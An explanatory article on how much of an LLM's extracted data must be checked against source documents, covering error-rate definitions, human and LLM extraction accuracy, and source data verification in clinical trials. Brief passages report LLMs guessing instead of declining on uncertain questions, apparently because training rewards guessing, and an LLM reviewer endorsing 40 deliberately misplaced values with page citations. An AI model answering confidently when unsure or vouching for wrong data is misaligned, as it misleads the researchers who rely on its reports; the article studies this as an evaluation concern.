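# How Much of an AI System's Extracted Data Must Be Checked Against Its Sources

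## What does it mean to check extracted data against its source?

Data extraction means taking facts from documents and putting them into a table or database, either by copying them or by working them out from the documents' contents. Until recently, people did nearly all of it by hand. Office workers keyed figures from insurance claims and purchase orders into company systems, as Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) describe in *ExtractBench*, and researchers copied trial results into spreadsheets. Companies and scientists now give some of this work to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read documents and write answers or structured data. LLMs make mistakes, as people do, so someone has to decide how much of their output to compare with the original documents.

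Suppose a researcher has an LLM extract 50 fields, such as sample size, from each of 200 research papers, producing a table of 10,000 values. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 extract 48 fields from each of eight papers on knee surgery in 27 minutes, for $1.97. At that rate, the 10,000 values would take about twelve hours and cost about $50. A person who needs one minute to find each value in its paper and compare the two would take 167 hours to check the table, a little over four working weeks.

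Real jobs look much like this one. In *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs redo a data set that people had compiled by hand from papers on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. They gave the LLMs 90 papers and asked for 42 fields per record. The original team had extracted 746 records from 100 papers, so a single paper often yields several records.

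### Discrepancies, errors and error rates

A value's source is the original document or record it came from, and it matters which document a checker treats as the original. In clinical trials, the usual test of data quality was to compare the database with the case report form, the trial's own form for each patient. Staff had often filled in that form from the medical record, and Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008) pointed out in *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* that the test rarely covered mistakes made in that step. LLM extraction has a similar problem. Lu and colleagues, like many others, first converted each PDF to plain text, and a checker who compares the table with that text will miss errors introduced by the conversion.

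A discrepancy is a difference between two versions of a value, either or both of which may be wrong, whereas an error is a difference from the true value. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* because studies often count discrepancies without establishing the correct value.

Differences between two extractions can far outnumber the errors in the first one. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates*, followed a study of about 1,800 newborns with opioid withdrawal, in which staff at 30 sites copied facts from medical records into a database. For 215 of the infants, a second person at the same site copied the facts again without seeing the first entries, and a script flagged 2,394 differences. Both copiers then went back to the medical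 records with the coordinating staff and settled each one. The first entry disagreed with the record in 573 cases. It was right in the other three quarters, so replacing it with the second copier's entry in those cases would have added errors to the data.

Two extractions of the same data can differ without anyone having made a mistake. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* compared data that two teams had taken from the same 40 study reports and found 27 discrepancies. It attributed only three to mistakes by the original reviewers. Nine came from differences in software, seven from reading numbers off graphs, and seven from reviews that had not fully specified which result to take. One remained unexplained.

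The error rate is the number of wrong fields divided by the number of fields inspected. The definitions of "wrong" and "field" can affect this rate more than the quality of the extraction does. The table shows the results of applying different rules to the newborn study and to GPT-5.2's work on the knee-surgery papers.

| Data | Counted as wrong | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn records | 573 errors | 48,880 fields, blank ones included | 1.2% |
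| Newborn records | 573 errors | 18,843 filled fields | 3.0% |
| Newborn records | 2,394 discrepancies | 18,843 filled fields | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2, knee surgery | 25 wrong values | 384 fields | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2, knee surgery | 25 wrong and 31 partly right values | 384 fields | 14.6% |

The 12.7% is a discrepancy rate, which is easy to mistake for an error rate. It is well above the 4.93% limit that the newborn study set beforehand, while the two true error rates are comfortably within that limit. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, note that such counting differences can change a rate by a factor of two or more, and that studies within one institution may count differently.

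Blank fields cause much of the difficulty in measuring accuracy. When a paper gives no value for a field, leaving it blank is correct and an LLM that invents a value has made an error, so there is a case for counting correct blanks. But many blanks are trivially right, such as the dose of a drug the patient never took, and counting them makes a table look more accurate than it is. Published tests of LLMs differ on whether to count them. Zhang and colleagues give credit for a correctly blank field, while Lu and colleagues do not.

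Whether a field counts as correct also depends on how much tolerance the check allows. Lu and colleagues accept a number within 2% of the reference value, while Zhang and colleagues require an exact match. If a paper gives a yield of 412 and the table has 418, the field is right under the first rule and wrong under the second. For descriptive items, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, recorded no error when the LLM had captured about 80% or more of the information. A single slip can also affect several fields. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports, the human extractor often read the three dimensions of a nodule correctly but failed to split them across the three fields meant for them. Different checkers might count that as one error or several.

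A researcher who quotes an error rate for the 200-paper table should also report the number of fields checked, the number of errors found, and how the checker treated blanks and partly correct values.

### Wrong values, omissions and misplaced values

The simplest kind of error is a wrong value. In an example from *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026), a control group has 17 participants but the extracted table lists 32. Anyone who opens the source paper at the right place will see the error.

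An omission is information that is in the source but missing from the extracted data. Missing fields made up 87.8% of the errors that Li and colleagues counted in the output of three LLMs. Omissions are hard to check because an empty cell may mean either that the paper contains nothing on the point or that the LLM missed it. *ExtractBench* (2026), a different benchmark from the one of the same name by Zhang and colleagues, handles this by separating fields that the system explicitly marked as empty from fields absent from its output. It counts an omission when the source has a value and the output has none, and an invention, usually called a hallucination, when the output has a value and the source has none. Instructing the LLM to write "not reported" instead of leaving a cell empty gives the checker a claim to test.

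Extraction can also miss whole rows, and the error rate does not reflect this because a missing row adds no fields to the count. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs often cut long lists short. If a paper describes eight experiments and the LLM returns six correct rows, a checker who starts from the table and looks up each value will find no errors. Finding the other two experiments requires reading the paper. Hamidi and colleagues likewise note that looking for omissions in data extracted from medical records requires reading the source, and several studies in their review reported that the checkers read all of it.

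A misplaced value is harder to notice than a wrong one because the number does appear in the source, but for another group of patients, another date or another experiment. In *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013) compared three reviews that had drawn on the same trials of hip operations. One review had swapped the sizes of a trial's two treatment groups, so that 18 dislocations among 89 patients became 18 among 91. It had also entered deaths at six months as deaths at one year.

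Misplaced values can reverse a finding. The main outcome in the intercropping data is the land-equivalent ratio, which is each crop's yield in the mixture divided by its yield when grown alone, added up over the two crops. A ratio above 1 means the mixture uses land better than separate fields. If barley yields 300 grams per square metre in the mixture and 400 alone, and peas yield 150 and 500, the ratio is 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05. If the LLM takes the yield of barley grown alone from a nearby fertilised plot, say 500, the ratio falls to 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 and the mixture looks worse than separate fields, even though every yield used is in the paper.

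Checks on the table alone will rarely catch this. Garza and colleagues note, in the newborn study, that a plausible but incorrect value from a medical record passes any test of whether the number falls in a sensible range. Searching the paper for the number doesn't help either, because the number is there. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers deliberately swapped columns and rows in a table that people had extracted, then had an LLM review it against the documents. The LLM flagged none of the 40 misplaced cells and cited page numbers in support of them. Checking a value properly means also checking its labels, such as the group, time and unit. Sometimes a single sentence holds several candidates. In the materials-science papers that Ning, Li and colleagues (2025) studied in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science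 Literature*, 96 of the records that people extracted came from sentences containing more than one material or value.

A disagreement over where a value should come from is not always an error. In one of the hip trials, two reviews counted six repeat operations in a group of 41 patients and the third counted three, because it left out operations that surgeons had planned but not yet performed. Carroll and colleagues call this a difference of selection and found such differences more common than errors. Either number is defensible, so a checker can mark one wrong only if someone wrote down beforehand what the field should contain.

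### Who checks, how much, and for what purpose

In clinical trials, this work is called source data verification (SDV), and it means comparing the data recorded for a trial with the patients' original records. The checker usually works for the trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, and compares the records during visits to the participating hospitals. In the protocol of *Randomized adaptive assessment of post COVID syndrome treatments (RAPID)*, for example, a clinical research associate does the checking, and the sources include hospital charts, laboratory notes, patients' diaries and the output of automated instruments. For decades many trials verified every data point, though the practice has been contested. In the 200-paper case, the researcher has to do the checking.

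Coverage is the share of extracted values that someone checks. The researcher could check all 10,000 values (100%), a random sample of, say, 500 (5%), or only the values that matter most. If eight of the 50 fields feed the study's main result, checking those fields means checking 1,600 values (16%). Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, argue for putting more effort into critical data, such as a review's primary outcomes, and less into background items.

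In practice people mix these approaches. Zhang and colleagues had a person check every field on 169 scanned forms but judged this too slow and costly for their whole collection of 4,869 pages. An eye-drop trial in premature babies, *Efficacy and safety of Mydriatic Microdrops for Retinopathy Of Prematurity Screening (MyMiROPS)*, planned to verify selected items, including consent and adverse events, for a random 25% of participants. Coverage can also change during a study. The malaria trial *Safe and efficacious artemisinin-based combination treatments for African pregnant women with malaria* started from at least 10% and had its monitors raise the figure at any site where data entry was unsatisfactory.

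Which option makes sense depends on whether the purpose of checking is to correct the errors found or to estimate how many errors the data contains. A method that serves one purpose may do almost nothing for the other.

If 3% of the researcher's 10,000 values are wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain about 15 of the 300 errors. Correcting those leaves 285 errors and lowers the table's error rate from 3% to 2.85%. Checking a sample therefore does very little to clean the data, but it is useful for estimating the error rate, since 15 errors in 500 randomly chosen values suggest a rate of roughly 3% in the 9,500 unchecked values. The precision of that estimate depends on the sample size.

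Checking the 1,600 critical values can remove most of the errors that would damage the main result, but it gives no estimate of the error rate among the other 8,400 values, which may be easier or harder to extract. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* tested Anthropic's LLM Claude on clinical trial reports, and 79 of Claude's 98 wrong extractions concerned numbers of participants. An error rate calculated from only those items would have been far too high for the whole table, and one calculated without them would have been far too low.

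Some checks are done only to estimate the error rate. Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, rechecked randomly selected participants in a trial that had planned no SDV, to find out how useful SDV would have been. This took a mean of 51 minutes per participant. An estimate can still improve the data if it is used to decide what happens next. In the newborn study, a site whose sample exceeded the limit had to check three more cases the same way, and a site that failed again had to retrain its staff before continuing. The checker must record how many fields were inspected, including the correct ones, because the error rate can't be calculated without that total. People who check only to correct the data tend to record only the errors.

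Checking every value serves both purposes at once, so far as the checker notices the errors.

### Matching the source and being true

All of these checks compare a value with a document, and the document may be wrong. If a nurse wrote down a patient's weight as 86 kilograms when it was 68, a perfect extraction puts 86 in the database and SDV passes it. Hamidi and colleagues argue that the old confidence in full checking was flawed because it assumed that data verified against the source must be correct. The checker can also make mistakes when comparing the two, and usually no gold standard exists to show which values are right.

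Tests of LLMs have the same difficulty because they need a reference standard, the best available version of the truth. In the study by Oami and colleagues, at least two people had extracted the reference data by conventional methods, but the evaluators' rule was still to go back to the publications and correct any mistakes they found in the reference. Sometimes the publication gives no clear answer. Of 164 errors that an LLM made in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, 11 involved ambiguous or clearly missing information that human reviewers also struggled with.

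Two sources for the same fact can also disagree. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* compares the side effects that Covid-19 drug trials listed in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov with those in the journal articles on the same trials, and counts a difference in the number of affected participants as an inconsistency. A number that an LLM copies from the article will pass a check against the article even if the registry lists a different one. A checker has to open both to notice the disagreement, and may need the trial's own records to find out which number is right.

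## How often do people and AI systems extract data wrongly?

How much checking a table needs depends partly on how many errors it starts with. Researchers have published error rates for people since the 1970s and for LLMs in the last few years. Both range from under 1% of values to more than a quarter. Much of the variation comes from how much the person or LLM has to interpret the source.

### Reading a record and typing a form

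The widest survey of human error is a meta-analysis by Garza and colleagues, which pools the results of earlier studies. They collected 93 papers from 1978 to 2008 that gave error rates for clinical data, and pooled 84 after excluding outliers. The rates varied greatly with how the data reached the database.

| How the data reached the database | Pooled error rate | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|
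| A person found the facts in a medical record (abstraction) | 6.57% | 0.70% to 27.84% |
| Software read them from paper forms (optical scanning) | 0.74% | 0.02% to 3.58% |
| One person typed them from a form (single data entry) | 0.29% | 0.04% to 6.50% |
| Two people typed the same form and a third settled differences (double data entry) | 0.14% | 0.04% to 0.33% |

In a table of 10,000 values, these rates would give 657 errors from abstraction and 29 from single data entry. Double entry would leave 14, but that is after one typist's entries have been checked against another's.

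A typist who copies a patient's weight from a form only has to reproduce one number in a labelled box. Someone who takes the weight from a hospital record has to find it first. The record may hold one weight from admission, another from the day of surgery and a third that the patient reported, perhaps in different units, and only one of them is right for the study. The person can make mistakes when searching for the weight, choosing between values or converting units, as well as when writing the number down.

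Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much searching this involves in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*. In a pilot with three patients' records, they had an LLM list every place that might answer each question for a registry of implanted heart devices. Questions about medical history and risk factors averaged 89 possible sources each, and the LLM could draw an answer from only 42% of them. Questions about demographics averaged about 15.

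Typing errors add to abstraction errors. A trial that compares its database only with the paper forms measures just the typing errors, and can underestimate its total error rate by a factor of about twenty.

Error rates for abstraction range from 0.7% to almost 28%, so the average is not much use in planning. Garza and colleagues could not explain the spread because the papers gave too little detail about how people had done the work. Training and supervision probably matter. In the newborn study, where Garza and colleagues trained every copier beforehand, 3.0% of filled fields were wrong, and the rate fell by about half a percentage point with each further round of quality control. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't establish how much of this was due to the training.

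The 6.57% figure is also old, and it may be too high or too low. The review stops at 2008 because later papers, written after hospitals began entering data straight into electronic systems, rarely described their methods well enough. Those systems can reject some impossible values as staff type them, which should lower the rate. But Garza and colleagues suspect that teams with low error rates were more likely to publish them, and that many chose counting rules that made their error rates look lower.

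Their own review also involved extracting data from papers, much like the 200-paper job. One person recorded the number of errors and the number of fields from every paper, then repeated this for a tenth of the papers at least a year later. The two readings were 97% consistent for the number of fields but only 85% consistent for the number of errors.

### LLMs reading medical records

After their pilot, Matheson and colleagues ran a larger test at another hospital, using the questions that American hospitals answer for a national registry of heart procedures. Two certified abstractors, whose job is to answer such questions from patients' records, separately answered up to 232 questions for each of 25 patients and then settled their differences, producing 4,214 reference answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and the smaller, older Claude Haiku 3.5 answered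 the simpler ones. For each question, the model received only the kinds of document that the abstractors had identified as relevant.

The LLMs matched the reference exactly on 87% of answers and partly on 2%. They were wrong on 9% and declined to answer 1%. The two abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers before they resolved their disagreements.

The abstractors have an advantage in this comparison because they wrote the reference standard. If two people agree on 98% of answers and the final answer is always one of their two, the average abstractor matches the reference 99% of the time, and any mistake they both made counts as correct. A third abstractor working separately would have been a fairer comparison. This advantage makes the gap of about ten points look somewhat larger than it is, but probably doesn't explain all of it. All four authors work for or advise Carta Healthcare, the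 company that ran the study.

Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, for which they turned 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables. This is an easier task because the LLM reads one section of one document at a time rather than searching a whole record. They used simple rules for the most regular sections and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the others, at a total cost of about €1,900. Three doctors then compared samples of the LLM output with the original text, making 13,744 judgements of single items. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% for test results to 99.8% for allergies.

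The doctors saw the extracted value while they judged it, and people who check that way miss some errors, so the true accuracy may be a little lower. In the section on past medical history, 95.2% of items were correct, but only 72.8% of patients had a history with no errors, because each history has about a dozen items and any one of them can be wrong.

### LLMs reading research papers

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 are closer to the 200-paper job. In the knee-surgery test by Vivekanantha and colleagues, two medical students separately extracted the reference data, and a surgical resident verified the combined version. The resident then graded GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro strictly, counting a correct average without its range as only partly right.

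Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, developed instructions for the models using 290 trials of insomnia therapy. They then tested the instructions on five newly found trials, from which two people had independently extracted the data.

*Automating data extraction in meta-research* covers papers in network psychometrics, a branch of psychology that models symptoms or traits as connected networks. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) gave seven LLMs 18 papers on calcium binding and a detailed prompt written by experts, and repeated every extraction five times. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) covers the most papers, 536, and compares the LLMs' extractions with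 people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* asked four LLMs for descriptive facts about AI studies of brain scans and counted only exact matches as correct.

| Study | Documents | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus* | 18 calcium-binding papers | Average of the top GPT, Opus and Gemini models | 92.6% |
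| *Automating data extraction in meta-research* | Psychometrics papers, about 770 answers per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% |
| *Automating data extraction in meta-research* | The same | GPT-5.2 | 88.7% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | 8 knee-surgery papers, 384 fields | GPT-5.2 | 85.4% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | The same | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.9% |
| Kataoka and colleagues | 5 insomnia trials | o3 | 75.3% |
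| *Leveraging Large Language Models* | 536 papers on disease spread | GPT-5 | 66.0% to 85.0%, by type of field |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models* | Neuroimaging AI papers | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models* | The same | GPT-5.2 | 46.5% |

Averages like these hide large differences between papers. In the knee-surgery test, the share of fields that both LLMs got fully right was 89.6% for one paper and 60.4% for another, with the same questions and instructions.

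### Numbers, long forms and charts

Kataoka and colleagues found that LLMs extracted numbers less accurately than text. OpenAI's o3 got 74.2% of numeric fields right and 81.7% of text fields, such as drug names and study designs. The older GPT-4o got 60.4% and 68.8%. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because numbers had to match exactly while two reviewers judged text by its meaning. Oami and colleagues found a larger gap with LLMs from 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet made no error in 92.4% of background items, such as how a trial was designed, but in only 80.7% of outcome data, such as deaths. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro were 90.2% and 27.8%.

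A number is easy to extract if the paper prints it plainly and the prompt specifies exactly which one to take. In the calcium-binding papers, GPT-5.5 correctly extracted 99.5% of the affinity values, which measure how tightly a molecule binds calcium.

Accuracy also dropped sharply as the number of fields per form rose in the other benchmark named *ExtractBench*, by Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), which covers 35 PDF documents and 12,867 fields. None of the LLMs tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, produced valid output on a financial form with 369 fields. Splitting a long form into shorter ones is an obvious remedy, but Kataoka and colleagues found that it can cause other errors.

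Charts are harder than text or tables because the values are often not printed, so the reader has to judge the height of a line against an axis. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) breaks down the output of several LLMs into correct points and four kinds of error. For GPT-5.1, misread values made up 22.8% of the total and points that were not in the chart made up 10.1%. Bar charts were easiest, and area charts were hardest because their filled regions overlap or are stacked. Scores on area charts ranged from 14 out of 100 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 79 for a Gemini model.

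The most powerful models still do poorly on many real documents, according to *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), published in November. Its 100 documents were designed to be difficult and include charts, maps, diagrams and totals that the system must calculate under stated conditions. Coding agents, which are LLMs that can write and run programs as they work, generally did better than LLMs that answer directly.

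A researcher who extracts 50 fields, a few of them read from graphs, should expect a much higher error rate in those few than in the rest. The table should note which values came from a graph.

### Omissions, wrong details and inventions

The public often associates LLMs with invented facts, but in most of these studies inventions are a small share of the errors. The doctors who reviewed the discharge summaries for Schwethelm and colleagues recorded 454 errors by type:

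- 231 omissions (51%), such as insulin missing from a list of medicines.
- 157 wrong attributes or categories (35%). In one, the source prescribed a single dose of a drug and the table had it as a daily dose.
- 42 changes of meaning (9%), as when the LLM took a figure in brackets after a vitamin's name for the dose.
- 14 fabrications (3%). One patient's note mentioned two stents without giving their location, and the LLM recorded them as coronary stents.
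- 10 passages cut off at the wrong place (2%).

The stent example may well be true, since most readers would guess the same, but it counts as an error because the source doesn't support it.

Older tests had similar results. Most of the errors Li and colleagues counted were also omissions, and missing and incorrect values together made up 91.4% of errors in the study by Oami and colleagues.

But omissions are not always the most common error, and a change of instructions can reverse the pattern. Kataoka and colleagues tried a batch method, which asked GPT-4o for four fields at a time and then asked again, one by one, about each field it had reported as having no data. On the insomnia trials, the method left empty only 2.8% of the fields that should have been empty and filled in the rest. Asking an LLM to look again for missing data may recover some omissions, but it can also turn correct blanks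 into wrong values. Newer LLMs also tend to return too much by adding results that are in the paper but were not requested, as they often did in the calcium-binding test.

### Accuracy falls as questions become ambiguous

Before their main test, Matheson and colleagues had the abstractors sort the registry's questions into six categories by how much judgement each needed. Accuracy fell steadily as the judgement needed increased.

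| Kind of question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the patient had a certain medicine or event | 96.1% |
| Whether the patient had a certain condition | 94.9% |
| Names, dates of birth and other administrative details | 93.7% |
| Laboratory and physical measurements | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 76.6% |
| Timing of events | 62.0% |

Accuracy varied more between individual items than between the averages. The LLMs were right for every patient on sex, diabetes and high blood pressure. They were right for 20% of patients on the time of arrival, which the ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the ward may each have recorded differently. They were right for 12% on the reason for the visit to the heart-procedure laboratory, which depends on a combination of symptoms, test results and doctors' notes.

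Questions with no single right answer can't fully explain the LLMs' low scores in the two hardest categories. Matheson and colleagues doubt this explanation because the abstractors agreed with each other 98% of the time on average, but they did not record agreement by category, and the abstractors could have disagreed much more often on a few hard questions. The two hardest categories contain 26 of the questions analysed, or roughly 650 answers. Even if all of the abstractors' 80 or so disagreements fell there, they would still have agreed on about 87% of those answers, while the LLMs averaged 74%. For the four timing questions alone, there are too few answers to rule this explanation out.

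The LLMs were told to answer when confident and decline when not, but they declined only 4.9% of the timing questions and got more than a third of them wrong. Matheson and colleagues suggest that LLMs guess because of how developers train them. If training rewards correct answers and gives no credit for declining, guessing is the better strategy.

The results on disease-spread papers show a similar pattern. GPT-5 matched people on 84.0% of fields that required one choice from a list and on 66.0% of those that allowed several. Its accuracy was below 60% on a field for the "main disciplines" of each paper, and two people could plausibly disagree about that field too.

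### Systematic and scattered errors

An overall error rate does not show whether the errors have a common cause. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, had an LLM draft a structured record for each of 111 papers on software security flaws, then checked the records against the papers. For 31 records from a second extraction pipeline, they logged the outcome for every value and found that 19 of 372 (5.1%) were wrong.

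All 19 errors were in the same field, which states whether people or an AI system wrote the code in a data set. The pipeline had entered "mixed" by default. According to the papers, people had written the code in 15 of these cases and an AI system in the other four. This field was wrong in 19 of the 31 records, or 61%, while the more than 300 values in other fields contained no errors. The overall error rate of 5.1% is calculated correctly, but it matches neither the rate for this field nor the rate for the others.

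These errors are systematic, meaning that one cause repeatedly produces the same kind of mistake. Once Nong and colleagues had found the cause, they corrected the field across the whole collection. They also found that some records repeated a paper's description of its data as "real-world", although the review defined the term more strictly.

Scattered errors have no such common cause. In one record, the LLM gave the size and labels of a different data set, which it had taken from a sentence about earlier work. Finding that mistake does not help a checker locate the others, so the checker has to read more records to find them.

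Scattered errors mostly add noise. Garza and colleagues point out that data errors can weaken a real correlation or hide a treatment's effect, and that the error rates in their review could force a trial to recruit at least 20% more patients to compensate. Systematic errors can push a result in one direction however much data there is. For example, a count of the data sets with mixed authorship among those 31 records would have been 19 too high.

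People make systematic errors too. The human extractor who kept failing to split the dimensions of thyroid nodules across three fields is an example.

Two LLMs can also fail on the same fields. In the knee-surgery test, GPT-5.2 failed to get 56 fields fully right, and Gemini 3 Pro also failed on 45 of them. If their failures had been unrelated, about eight would have overlapped. The likely causes are unclear papers, unclear instructions or the strict grading, all of which affected both LLMs. At least one of the two was fully right on 339 fields (88.3%), going by the counts in the paper's results table. The paper's abstract gives 365 (95.1%), which the table does not support, so a researcher who copied the abstract's figure accurately would still have extracted a wrong number.

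Other errors change each time the LLM runs. Oami and colleagues ran the same extraction three times over several weeks, and the three outputs for outcome data agreed in only 45% to 66% of cases, depending on the LLM. They used models from 2024, but consistency was still a problem for the leading models of 2026 in the calcium-binding test.

### Why figures from different studies cannot be ranked

GPT-5.2 appears three times in the table of research papers, with 88.7%, 85.4% and 46.5% correct. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the documents, the questions and the scoring. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* explains its low figures by saying that earlier studies mostly asked for clearly stated values in predictable documents. Its exact-match scoring will also have rejected answers that a human grader would have accepted.

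Kataoka and colleagues' batch method was 54.9% accurate on the insomnia trials but 96.3% accurate on ten trials of psoriasis drugs. The method fills in almost every blank, which did little harm on the psoriasis data because few values were missing. If two research teams had each published one of these results, readers would probably have concluded that one team's method was far better.

Even within one data set, average accuracy depends on how the answers are weighted. In the heart registry test, 89.6% of the LLMs' answers were fully or partly right. The figure falls to 84.0% if each question counts equally, whether it applied to one patient or all 25, because the easy questions applied to more patients.

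Judges also disagree with each other. The accuracy figures for the discharge summaries exclude items the doctors marked as ambiguous, which made up 24.2% of all judgements on medicines at discharge. When a note didn't give a drug's strength, one doctor routinely marked the item as ambiguous while the others approved it.

Mistakes in the reference standard also distort the scores. In the calcium-binding test, the LLMs' answers exposed several errors in the data that people had compiled. Some of the reference values for the insomnia trials came from letters to the trials' authors and were not in the papers, so no LLM could have found them there. *PlotPick* (2026), which presents a tool that reads numbers from scientific figures, checked figures where several LLMs disagreed with the reference and found that some reference tables contained columns that the charts did not show. This method is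 efficient, but it misses any wrong reference value that the LLMs happened to match.

For the same reasons, the 6.57% error rate for human abstraction and the 9% of wrong answers in the heart registry test don't show that people are slightly better. The human figure pools decades of studies with different forms, records and counting rules.

Comparisons within one study are safer because every model is tested on the same documents and scored the same way. In these comparisons, newer and larger models do better. On the five insomnia trials, o3 scored 75.3% and GPT-4o 61.6%. On the disease-spread papers, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by three to eight points on all three types of field. Models newer than any in the table are already available and will probably do better still, but we can't tell from these studies how much better they would do on a particular set of papers.

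If the researcher with 200 papers used GPT-5.2 and its accuracy fell between the two better results, roughly 1,100 to 1,500 of the 10,000 values would be wrong or incomplete. If the papers were more like the neuroimaging ones, the number would be above 5,000. The researcher can find out which by checking a random sample of the table's values.

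## What did clinical trials gain by checking every data point?

For decades, drug companies paid for source data verification (SDV) of most or all of a trial's data. Several research teams have since measured its effects, either by studying the logs of trial databases or by verifying a trial's data after the trial had ended. They found that SDV corrected few values and rarely altered a trial's main result. It was more useful for finding medical events that hospital staff had not reported. Its effect on fraud is largely unmeasured.

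### How full checking became the custom

Hamidi and colleagues date the earliest reported use of source data verification (SDV) to 1746. Sponsors came to rely on it because people make many mistakes when copying facts from medical records, and because a sponsor that had checked everything could answer doubts about its data by saying that it all matched the source.

A fraud gave American funders another reason to check. The National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP) was a group of American and Canadian researchers who ran large cancer trials with government money. One trial compared removing only a breast tumour with removing the whole breast, and women used its results to choose their operations. For nearly a decade, Roger Poisson, a surgeon at St. Luc Hospital in Montreal, enrolled ineligible women in NSABP trials and falsified their records to hide it. According to Time's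 *Dr. Roger Poisson* (2012), investigators found two sets of patient books in his laboratory, one marked "true" and the other "false".

The fraud was discovered when an assistant at the NSABP's offices in Pittsburgh pulled a patient's file and found two copies of the same medical report, identical except for one critical fact, according to The Cancer Letter's *Discovering fraud in breast cancer research*. The head of the trial then waited eight months before telling the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded the trial.

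In April 1994, after the public had learned that 14 studies contained falsified data, the director of the National Cancer Institute apologised to Congress. He said the institute had made major changes to how it monitored and audited trials, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Apologizes For Mismanagement Of NSABP, Says Fisher Resisted Criticism* (1994). The institute's own audit later concluded that the data behind the breast surgery result were adequate.

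The scandal tightened monitoring, but it did not lead the NIH to check everything. According to GAO's *NIH Extramural Clinical Research* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, NIH institutes sent monitors mostly to large and complex trials because monitoring was expensive and caused delays. In a trial of Alzheimer's treatments at 35 sites, the official in charge estimated that monitors had delayed data entry by six months, but thought the delay was worthwhile.

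A 1996 international guideline called for on-site monitoring of trials in general but did not say how much data to verify. Drug companies went further than it required. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues write in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (2012) that people often misread the guideline and that trials routinely included unnecessary on-site monitoring.

Estimates of SDV's share of a trial's cost range from 25% to 40%, but some may be too high because they include other work. For example, Tudur Smith and colleagues cite an estimate of 25% to 30% for large heart trials, but it covers all on-site monitoring. Hamidi and colleagues cite an estimate that SDV takes 46% of on-site monitoring time. If costs are proportional to time, SDV alone would account for about 12% to 14% of the cost of those heart trials. A 2005 survey of Swedish drug companies put the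 cost of SDV at about $90 million for one drug's programme of late-stage trials.

### How many values did SDV correct?

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) is the broadest analysis. It covers 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors, using records held by Medidata, which supplies software for running trials. In each trial, monitors had verified at least 30% of the data.

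The records did not always give the reason for a correction, so the researchers inferred it from the timing. They credited SDV with a correction if staff made it while a monitor's question about the data was open or, when nobody else had raised a question, soon after a monitor had verified data from the same patient visit.

Staff corrected 3.7% of the data after first entering it. Automatic queries, which the software raises when a value looks impossible or inconsistent, led to corrections in 1.4% of the data. Other reviews by data managers, doctors and statisticians led to corrections in 1.2%. Source data verification (SDV) led to corrections in 1.1%, with a higher rate in cancer trials (2.7%) and a lower one in studies of how the body absorbs and clears a drug (0.5%).

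All ten authors worked for drug companies or Medidata, and the paper came from an industry group that was already promoting reduced SDV. But their method probably doesn't understate SDV's share of the corrections, because other reviewers might later have caught some of the errors credited to SDV.

A count of corrections does not show how many errors remain. Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, measured the remaining errors in three large randomised trials. During the trials, monitors had verified all the data for some patients and part of the data for others. After the databases closed to changes, checkers verified every field for all 2,566 patients, more than 3 million in total.

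Andersen and colleagues found that 0.45% of fields were wrong. The rate was 0.27% for patients whose data the monitors had fully verified and 0.53% for those whose data they had partly verified, and no hospital had a rate of zero. Full checking halved the errors, but there were few to remove: a table of 10,000 values would have 27 errors after full checking and 53 after partial checking. The researchers calculated that monitors had to verify about 370 fields to avoid one error, which would take about six hours at one minute per field.

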